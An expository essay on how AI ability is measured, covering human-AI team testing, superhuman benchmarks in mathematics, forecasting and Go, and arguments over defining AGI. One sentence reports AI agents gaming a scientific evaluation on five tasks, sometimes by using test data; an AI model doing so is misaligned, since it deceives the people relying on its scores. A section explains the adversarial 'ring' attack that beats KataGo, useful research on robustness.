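An AI system has since managed a real shop in San Francisco. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, or about $500 a day. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved its employees' requests for leave without considering the consequences.

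The loss alone shows little about ability, because many new shops lose money at first and no human manager ran a second shop for comparison. The rent and the leave are better evidence, since any competent manager would have dealt with both. A current model would easily answer an exam question about whether a shop should pay its rent, but the AI manager had to remember the rent every month, among hundreds of other things, without being asked. The landlord's claim is against the people behind the shop, because an AI system has no money or legal standing of its own.

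Mollick's trial of a business went better, partly because he ended it before any customer paid. He asked Fable for a company that would earn $20,000 a year and take twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning, and read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students. He guesses that a few hours of human work a week could fill the gaps.

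### Testing the team

Testing an AI alone may be a mistake if a few human hours can turn a plausible plan into a working business. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They want evaluators to ask how much more people can achieve with an AI, rather than the usual question of whether the AI can do the task instead of them.

Part of their argument is that developers work towards whatever benchmarks reward, so tests of solo performance encourage products that replace workers, and developers get no credit for a system that asks good questions or teaches its user something. Benchmarks certainly influence researchers, but it is less clear that better ones would change what companies buy, since an employer that wants to cut its wage bill will look for products that replace workers whatever the benchmarks measure.

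Their argument from performance is stronger. Testing a model alone would miss two effects that appear when people work with it. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others showing that the most accurate AI can make a worse partner, because people find it hard to predict when a complex model will err. In Chen and Chan's study of creative work, non-experts who had a language model comment on their drafts came closer to expert quality, while experts who let it write the draft did worse because they stuck too closely to its version.

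A team's score doesn't show who contributed what. Suppose people score 60% alone, an AI scores 80% alone, and the two together score 75%. The team does 15 points better than the people alone but 5 points worse than the AI alone. A report that gave only the 75% and the 60% would make the teamwork look like a success. Margondai and colleagues report from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that human-AI teams often do worse than the stronger partner alone, although most of those experiments predate current language models. In the accountants' study at Mercor, the AI got a perfect score alone, so no team could improve on it.

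Unaided tests are also the only direct way to find out whether an AI outperforms people, and they are essential for systems that will act unsupervised. Kulveit and colleagues agree that these tests should continue, and give self-driving cars as an example of a system that needs robust testing on its own. They propose three levels of testing: cheap solo benchmarks for screening, simulated human partners for quick design experiments, and real participants for systems close to release. They concede that simulated partners probably don't get tired or make the range of mistakes that real users make.

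For a first trial, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real problem reports from open-source software, with four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The participants would also solve a separate set of problems without help before and after the session with the AI, to see whether their skill had changed.

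## Measuring performance above the best people

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, has a maximum score of 42 points. Claude Opus 5 scored all 42 on the 2026 problems, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI software. A few teenagers get full marks in most years, so a perfect score can't show whether the model is level with them or far above them.

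People also write the answer keys. A model that knows more than its examiners may give a right answer and lose the point, so errors like those Epoch AI found in FrontierMath do the most damage at the top of the scale. Noam Brown of OpenAI claimed in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", as Mowshowitz records. Testing such a claim requires a measure that doesn't stop where people stop. There are four main ways to get one:

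- Direct contests set the system against the best people, in games, forecasting or even persuasion. They show who beats whom, but only among those who took part.
- With machine-checked answers, a program decides whether an answer is right. The examiner doesn't need to know the answer, but somebody has to state the problem in a form that a program can check.
- Problems that no one has solved have no human score to match. A correct solution goes beyond what people had achieved, provided that it really is new.
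- In blind judgement, experts compare pieces of work without knowing who made them. This works where no program can mark the result, but judges may fail to recognise work that is better than their own.

"Superhuman" means better than the best people on a stated measure under stated conditions. Each of the four methods can justify the word only for what it measured.

### Elo ratings

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score in a game between them is

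$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is $1/(1 + 0.1) \approx 0.91$. Over 100 games A should collect about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between their actual and expected scores. With a constant of 20, A would gain 1.8 points for beating B and drop 18.2 for losing.

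This is the curve from item response theory, with an opponent in place of a test question. The scale has no maximum, because a program can keep gaining points by beating other programs long after people have stopped being useful opponents. But comparing the program with people then depends on a chain of results. If a champion loses to program B at odds of 10 to 1, and B loses to program C at the same odds, the formula gives C odds of 100 to 1 against the champion, though the two have never played each other. The formula assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to the next.

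### A circle of winners in Go

That assumption failed in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one in 2016, and later programs, including KataGo, which anyone can download, became far stronger than any champion. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings.

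By the Elo formula, a program with that record should be about 600 points stronger than KataGo. Yet the adversaries played Go badly, and human amateurs could beat them easily. KataGo beat the amateurs but lost to the adversaries. No set of ratings can fit all these results, because KataGo's rating would have to be both higher and lower than the adversaries'.

Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The best-known attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts learned to use it without a computer's help and consistently beat such programs.

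KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the ring attack still won 65% of games against the network of December 2023. After another round of training with new positions, a further version won 56%, even when KataGo searched 16 times as much before each move. The training helped but did not remove the weakness. In Elo terms, the attackers' lead shrank from about 600 points to about 40, though the settings differed.

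People never had to pass a test like this, because nobody can practise against a fixed copy of a champion for as many games as they like, as the attackers could with KataGo. Champions may have blind spots too, but a professional who lost once to the ring trick would probably not fall for it again.

KataGo was "superhuman" in the sense that it would beat the best people when they played Go in the usual way, but it could still lose to a weaker player or to a person who had studied its weaknesses. This hardly matters for a program that only plays Go, but it would matter a great deal for one that screens bank payments, because thieves have every reason to look for similar weaknesses.

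### Forecasting cups

An AI system has also won one of the seasonal cups on Metaculus, a site where people estimate the probability of future events. Forecasting makes a good contest because forecasts are scored against what happens. Nobody has to know the answers in advance, and they can't leak into the training data before the event.

Winning one cup is still weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Seven times out of ten it will happen, and a contestant who said 95% will score better than one who correctly said 70%. The accurate forecaster will do better over many questions, but a cup may have too few for that, and in a large field some overconfident contestant is likely to get lucky. Several good finishes by the same system would be more convincing than one first place.

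### Mathematics with known answers

At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Five students got full marks. The olympiad's own coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. Claude Opus 5's perfect score a year later deserves less weight because it comes second-hand from the blog of a vendor, MindStudio. MindStudio also reports that the model used no tools, and that one solution needed a fresh attempt after the model ran out of space.

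FrontierMath was supposed to leave much more room for scores to rise. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems, and a program can check the final answers. When Tier 4, the hardest part, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By April 2026, the leading models scored between 16.7% and 39.6%, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. The first and last scores are not quite comparable, since the original set had 50 problems and Epoch corrected it in between, but no correction could explain such a large rise.

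Every Tier 4 problem was written by someone who knew the answer, so a perfect score matches what the problem writers could do as a group, much as a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 matches the human panel. The 43 problems come from different fields, so probably no single mathematician could solve them all. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence of superhuman breadth but weaker evidence of superhuman depth.

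Proofs allow a stricter check than final answers. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the prover spells out every step and a computer confirms that each one follows from the last. A person still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

Performance above the best people is easy to mismeasure. Left to Solve, a website that a student launched in November 2026, invites people to use their AI agents on open problems. Within days it reported 2,616 solutions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that the solutions include valid proofs of wrongly stated problems and results mathematicians already knew.

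### Problems that nobody had solved

Even a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. This was a useful literature search, but it wasn't a mathematical discovery.

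In 2026, AI systems at Google DeepMind solved nine Erdős problems that had no known solution, two of which had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The systems used Lean to check their proofs. How impressive this is depends partly on how many people had tried the problems, because a problem can stay open for decades if few people work on it.

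The comparison also depends on how often the systems fail. On Epoch's own set of 68 Erdős problems, AI solved two (about 3%) within a fixed budget. A list of successes without the number of attempts would hide the failure rate.

When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, it said it had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related papers, or about nine groups for every hundred problems, though a group isn't the same as a solved problem. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

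Verification of the results is incomplete. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release said that the collection included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but did not endorse the findings (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

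Some of the papers are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". An unreadable proof can still be correct, but only a machine check supports it, and the proofs without a Lean version don't have one.

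The strongest case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that would limit how far the count of prime numbers can differ from mathematicians' estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a proof he had made with Claude. According to *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, in Uruguay's *El País*, his paper was four pages long and the Lean version more than 17 million lines. A week later Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reported that the proof had passed checks by several independent programs and that the proven statement matched the hypothesis. By the end of the month Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written up the central steps for human readers.

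Generations of leading mathematicians tried to solve this problem, so it didn't stay open through neglect. One of OpenAI's manuscripts reportedly claims a weaker version of the hypothesis. If the full hypothesis is true, so is the weaker version, whether or not OpenAI's argument holds up. But Alpöge is a mathematician and worked with Claude throughout, so the proof is a record for a person and an AI working together.

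### Dividing the credit

When people contribute to a solution, someone has to work out what the AI added. A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on it. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, then spent about $15 million on computing power to find a solution. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle the dispute, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who had the idea.

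The same problem came up in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

A claim that AI has outdone people has to exclude whatever the people contributed, even though human scientists also build on other people's work and still get credit for their discoveries. "Helped discover" could mean anything from having the decisive idea to sorting a list of candidates. A complete record of what the group gave Claude would narrow this down, and a second run in which the model started from published work alone would be better still.

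### Blind judges

Lean can't check most research, so somebody has to judge its quality. In one experiment, 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks producing a study each, mostly about AI. In a blind comparison, the agents' papers scored higher than recent human papers for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. A new method, concept or type of problem appeared in 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agents'.

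Language models supplied some of these ratings, which is a serious weakness. The study found that reviewers who saw only a paper's text missed errors in the code behind it. Human judges would have the same difficulty, and judging gets harder as the work improves. An expert can usually tell which of two papers is clearer, but may dismiss an original idea as a mistake.

### Beating the expert's score

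*Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reported that Claude beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 programming tasks from science, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. The systems had up to 12 hours to improve working programs, and hidden test cases determined the final score. EconoTimes doesn't name the benchmark or its makers, so the result is hard to check.

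Each system ran each task only once, and results can vary widely between runs. When *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same particle-physics analysis three times under identical settings, the model's scores ranged from 8% to 89% of the expert reference. Over a hundred tasks, much of this luck evens out in the total, but a single run of each task doesn't show which of the 86 wins Claude could repeat.

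A program can also score higher overall and still be a worse product. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computing projects, nearly all from published research, and deleted each paper's main contribution from its code. The agent had five hours to write a replacement that beat the original on every measure and every hidden workload. The replacement for a video program, for example, had to be at least 4% faster with almost no loss of picture quality. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 58% of its runs, the best result of 12 agents. On 16 of the tasks, no agent succeeded. Most runs that beat the original on the combined score failed on at least one measure.

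Some of the winning programs contained real ideas. One task was to look up a database entry without revealing to the server which one. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, borrowing a technique that disk arrays use to recover lost data, and saved far more bytes than any other successful run. Mang and colleagues noticed this only when they read the code, because a tiny saving would also have passed.

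These comparisons depend on how good the experts are. Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, built their references by reproducing a published method for each of 12 problems. At least one of eight models beat the reference on seven of them. The researchers describe the reference as a point of comparison, not an upper limit. Picking the best of eight models for each problem also raises the AI score, just as using a panel raises the human score.

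Published records can also be easy to beat. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents beat the best published result on all 20 scientific benchmarks, mainly through engineering optimisation rather than scientific reasoning. The original scientists may have stopped tuning their programs once they had enough for a paper. In an earlier set of 12 tasks without the study's safeguards, the agents gamed the evaluation on five, sometimes by using the test data.

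A model can also write better code than experts without being able to replace them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, the best agent of 2025 passed 2.5%, while Opus 5.5 reached 21.25% in November 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.25%, according to El País.

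### What people could do with more time

The claim that an AI exceeds what people could do is much harder to support than the claim that it beat the best score people have recorded. A record depends on how long people worked and how much they wanted to win. In *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an older set of research-engineering tests from METR, 61 experts had eight hours per attempt, and only 24% of the attempts matched or beat the reference solutions. An AI that narrowly beat those references would be ahead of most of these experts on an eight-hour clock, but that would be little evidence of what they could have done in a month.

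A drug-discovery benchmark from the company Deep Origin shows how much a time limit can lower human scores. In 2025 the best AI system scored 33.5%, almost the same as the 33.6% human experts scored in ten hours. Without a time limit, the experts reached 77.8%, according to Deep Origin's *when last year became ancient history*. The AI results are old, but the human results still show that a ten-hour score can be less than half of what people are capable of. Testers could give people progressively more time to see where their scores level off, but this takes a great deal of skilled labour, so most studies use only one time limit.

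Some achievements go beyond anything people have done, even though people could in principle match them. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to carry out an extremely long calculation from his old field. Physicists knew how to do it in principle, but it seemed out of reach in practice. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, describes how Claude finished it within about a month. A large enough team with enough computing time might have managed it too. People had already had 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is longer than any benchmark will give its human participants, but even that doesn't prove they would never have found a proof.

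## General ability and uneven profiles

In 2026, one AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and another fell behind on rent for the shop it was managing. This kind of uneven profile, far above people on some tasks and below them on others that people find similar, is called jaggedness. It makes "has AI reached human level in general?" a much harder question than "can AI beat us at chess?", because someone has to decide how much weight to give each task.

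General ability at roughly human level is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could do essentially any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently in 2001. The many current definitions differ over what would count as evidence.

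### Five definitions

In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as success across all possible environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. The evidence would be good results in a huge variety of computer-generated worlds, and no human would need to take part. Nobody can work out the exact score, because no general method exists for finding $K$. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment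 on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that there is an objectively correct way to weight the problems. With other weights, another agent could come first.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in learning new skills. His full formula has many terms, but its core is a ratio, averaged over tasks:

$$\frac{\text{how far the task goes beyond what the system has met}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

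By this definition, a program that learned chess from 100 games is far more intelligent than one that learned to play equally well from 10 million. An exam score alone is poor evidence of this kind of intelligence because it doesn't show how much preparation went into it.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses work rather than tests as evidence, and work is at least closer to ability than profit is. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. For example, if nurses' pay doubled, a system that can't nurse might no longer count as AGI, even though its abilities were the same.

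Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want a profile instead of a single score. They divide human cognition into eight basic faculties and two that combine them:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or movements)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring it)
- executive functions (planning, holding back impulses, switching approach)
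- problem solving, a combined faculty
- social cognition, also combined

Private tests would give the system a percentile among educated adults for each faculty. The paper suggests no way to combine the ten percentiles into one, but it predicts that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Nobody can yet produce a reliable profile, because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

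Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) combine their results into a single score. They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. They score a system on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means the system matches a well-educated adult. One of the ten is storing new long-term memories, so a system that can't do this at all could still score 90.

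### One profile, several verdicts

Here is an invented system, with the percentage of people it outperforms on each of DeepMind's faculties:

| Faculty | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Perception | 40 |
| Generation | 97 |
| Attention | 75 |
| Learning | 12 |
| Memory | 85 |
| Reasoning | 96 |
| Metacognition | 45 |
| Executive functions | 55 |
| Problem solving | 95 |
| Social cognition | 70 |

The system's mean percentile is 67, well above the median person. Its minimum is 12, for learning, where 88% of people are better. The system is above the human median on seven of the ten faculties, so it counts as AGI if AGI has to match people on "most" faculties, but not if it has to match them on "almost all".

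Even the mean depends on the weights. The other nine faculties average about 73, so if learning counts for half of the total, the overall score is $0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 73 \approx 43$, which puts the system below the median. Any weight above about 38% for learning has the same result. Someone who shares Chollet's view could easily choose such a weight, and the test results would not show that they were wrong.

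A reason to use the minimum is that a single serious weakness can ruin a whole project, but hardly anyone would pass. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The faculties are correlated, so the share would be larger, but most people would still fail, which makes the minimum an odd definition of human level.

### The argument in *Nature*

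Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Clear cases, such as people, fix what is sufficient.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.
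3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. Language models say and do things that we would accept as evidence of intelligence in a person.
5. The best explanation of this behaviour is that the models have general intelligence.

The evidence comes in three tiers, as Erika Johnson reports for the authors' university. The first is the level of the Turing test, meaning basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, another group at the university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier consists of gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier demands revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four scholars claim only the first two tiers for AI, and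 point out that few people reach the third. (The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nine months later, is a candidate for the third, if a joint result counts.)

### Objections to the definition

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, calls the definition circular, because a "cognitive" ability is usually just one that takes intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because a definition based on performance can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't distinguish it from pyrite. Feser defines intelligence as the linked capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to the next.

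In response to the demand for a sharper definition, the authors say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't. Feser is right that clear cases don't settle an unclear one, but neither does his own definition, since a model that works through a new problem step by step at least appears to reason from one proposition to the next. His verdict depends on a separate claim, that computers can only simulate reasoning.

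Others object to the word "AGI". Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that the claim depends on changing the term's historical meaning. The blog post *Turing cycles* similarly objects to the slip from "general intelligence" to a term that makes people think of superintelligence and robots from films. Marcus has a point about the history, because Gubrud used "AGI" to mean systems that could do nearly any job that needs a human mind, and the language models of February 2026 could not. But a defender could give up the label and keep the claim about breadth and depth.

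Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that general intelligence exists, as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but deny that it comes in levels along a single scale. They say that equally plausible models of intelligence could give very different results for the same system. They also question using people as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, and people can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability with mistakes that few humans would make.

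This is a serious problem for "human-level" and a smaller one for "general", but it doesn't affect every comparison. If one system beats another on every faculty, it ranks higher whatever the weights. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would therefore rank above a person at the median on all ten. The invented system can't be ranked against that person in this way, because each scores higher than the other on at least one faculty.

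### Bodies, goals and lasting learning

The authors also say that general intelligence doesn't need a body or independent goals, which adds to the list in the second premise. On bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds it inconsistent to start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then call it human-centred bias when critics ask for the tasks that involve movement.

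On goals, they concede that models typically act only when a user starts a task, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. In the same discussion, Will Conner objects that a generally intelligent system has to form new goals when it meets a new situation. The San Francisco shop and its overdue rent show why this might matter.

The objection about lasting learning is harder to answer. A model's weights stay fixed after training, while people use it. An instance can read notes from earlier sessions, but it doesn't change the way a new employee does over her first year. A physicist who commented on an essay at Noahpinion attributes this to "catastrophic forgetting". If a developer simply trains a model on new material, it quickly overwrites what the model learned before. Developers therefore have to mix and schedule the data carefully, and a model can't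 just learn as it goes.

The nearest reply, about efficiency, is that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed one year. This contradicts Chollet, for whom the faster learner would be more intelligent. It also doesn't address the objection, which is about whether a model in use can keep what it learns, because both chess masters can keep what they learn.

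David Duffy, also at Daily Nous, has a better defence. He compares language models to people with neurological deficits such as Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think that such deficits show a lack of general intelligence. That seems right, so the comparison supports the claim that language models have general intelligence as the *Nature* article defines it. But someone who couldn't remember last week would struggle in most jobs, so the comparison also counts against calling the models AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

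### Strange mistakes

Models are brittle, which counts against the premise that they behave as intelligent people do. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell contrasts their success in advanced mathematics with their failures on elementary problems. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. The models drew the possums well enough but put the labels almost anywhere, with "ear" pointing to a foot.

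The authors reply that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often state falsehoods confidently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that odd failures don't disprove general intelligence, since any strange intelligence will have some. By the same reasoning, an excellent result on one type of task doesn't prove ability on others, which weakens the authors' evidence from olympiads. Particular failures also tend to disappear. Another commenter at Leiter Reports attributed the possum labels to image software that developers had added late to language models, and expected a fix within one to three years.

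So a few silly mistakes prove little, but their pattern matters. One reader at Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers might be wrong, and that her actual errors should match, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Knowing where one might be wrong is metacognition, one of DeepMind's ten faculties and among those that lack good tests. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time but says when it is unsure may be more useful than one that is wrong 2% of the time and gives no warning.

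### The best explanation

An inference to the best explanation goes from evidence to whatever best explains it. If the street is wet in the morning, it probably rained overnight. That inference is much weaker for someone who has just seen a street-cleaning lorry go by.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the behaviour of language models can be explained without intelligence. Engineers designed and built the models and know their operating principle, which is statistical optimisation for predicting the next piece of text. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so there is no rival explanation to intelligence in humans. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

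The same principle describes a model that proves theorems and a model that can't add. It explains how developers trained both, but not why one succeeds. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says in Johnson's report that "we do not understand why we were successful". Besides, a system can be intelligent even if we know how it works. If neuroscientists one day explained every thought in terms of cells and chemicals, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

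The philosopher Tim Maudlin, at Daily Nous, gives a more careful version of the argument. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a fruit was grown, but not after learning that people have spent years making convincing fakes. Maudlin concludes that it is reasonable, not biased, to take a machine's origins into account. He also imagines a look-up table that stores a reply to every possible input. It could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

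The lookup table shows that behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence. It fails as a rival explanation because it is too large to exist. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ possible inputs of 100 words, and the visible universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin grants that the table is impossibly large, but answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller. His answer assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needed to show.

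Feser rejects the whole method. He says computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence. In the same way, no one needs to test whether Penn and Teller are only simulating magic, because everyone knows what kind of methods conjurors use. If he is right, no test result could count in a machine's favour. One of his readers asked whether this means there is any task that computers will never be able to do. Unless there is, Feser's argument is about what intelligence is, and it doesn't help a company or an army find out what AI can do.

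### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might one day date the creation of AGI to GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia makes AI chips and is a major partner of OpenAI. But Altman had recently called AGI a poorly defined and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

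AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, and found that none of them is generally accepted. Its list of OpenAI's reported scores includes the near-perfect result on FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores can't simply go into a profile like the one above, because 41.4%, for example, may be better or worse than most people would do.

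For some of the proposed tests, including Turing's, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' work. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra only formalised and verified it. Combining the best results of several systems would give a profile that no single system has.

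Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. It has ten very different tasks, and success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Like the share of faculties above the median, this is a count, and the invented system's seven out of ten would just miss a threshold of eight. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. They probably would, but if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, such failures alone wouldn't show that Astra lacks general intelligence.

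OpenAI's charter sets a stricter test, and the company's own figures don't support Brockman. In October its agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they don't yet outperform the people who do such work for a living.

### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick's review of Claude Fable 5.2 in One Useful Thing defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts on most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer. The definition deliberately leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. It is also lenient, because a system could meet it by matching 51% of experts on 51% of tasks, even if it were useless at the rest. Even by this standard, Mollick's verdict was "almost", and he calls the model "Jagged AGI".

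Mollick gave Fable a single prompt, and it turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He could find no public instructions for doing this, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games for it. He also asked it to make a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result, which he thinks would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless course website with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model gave confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poem.

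The model fixed each of these problems in minutes but found none of them on its own. Mollick wonders whether he caused some of them by not saying what he wanted. These are one professor's trials on tasks he chose, but they suggest that the gaps have shifted from factual errors to poor judgment of quality, which is harder to measure with a benchmark.

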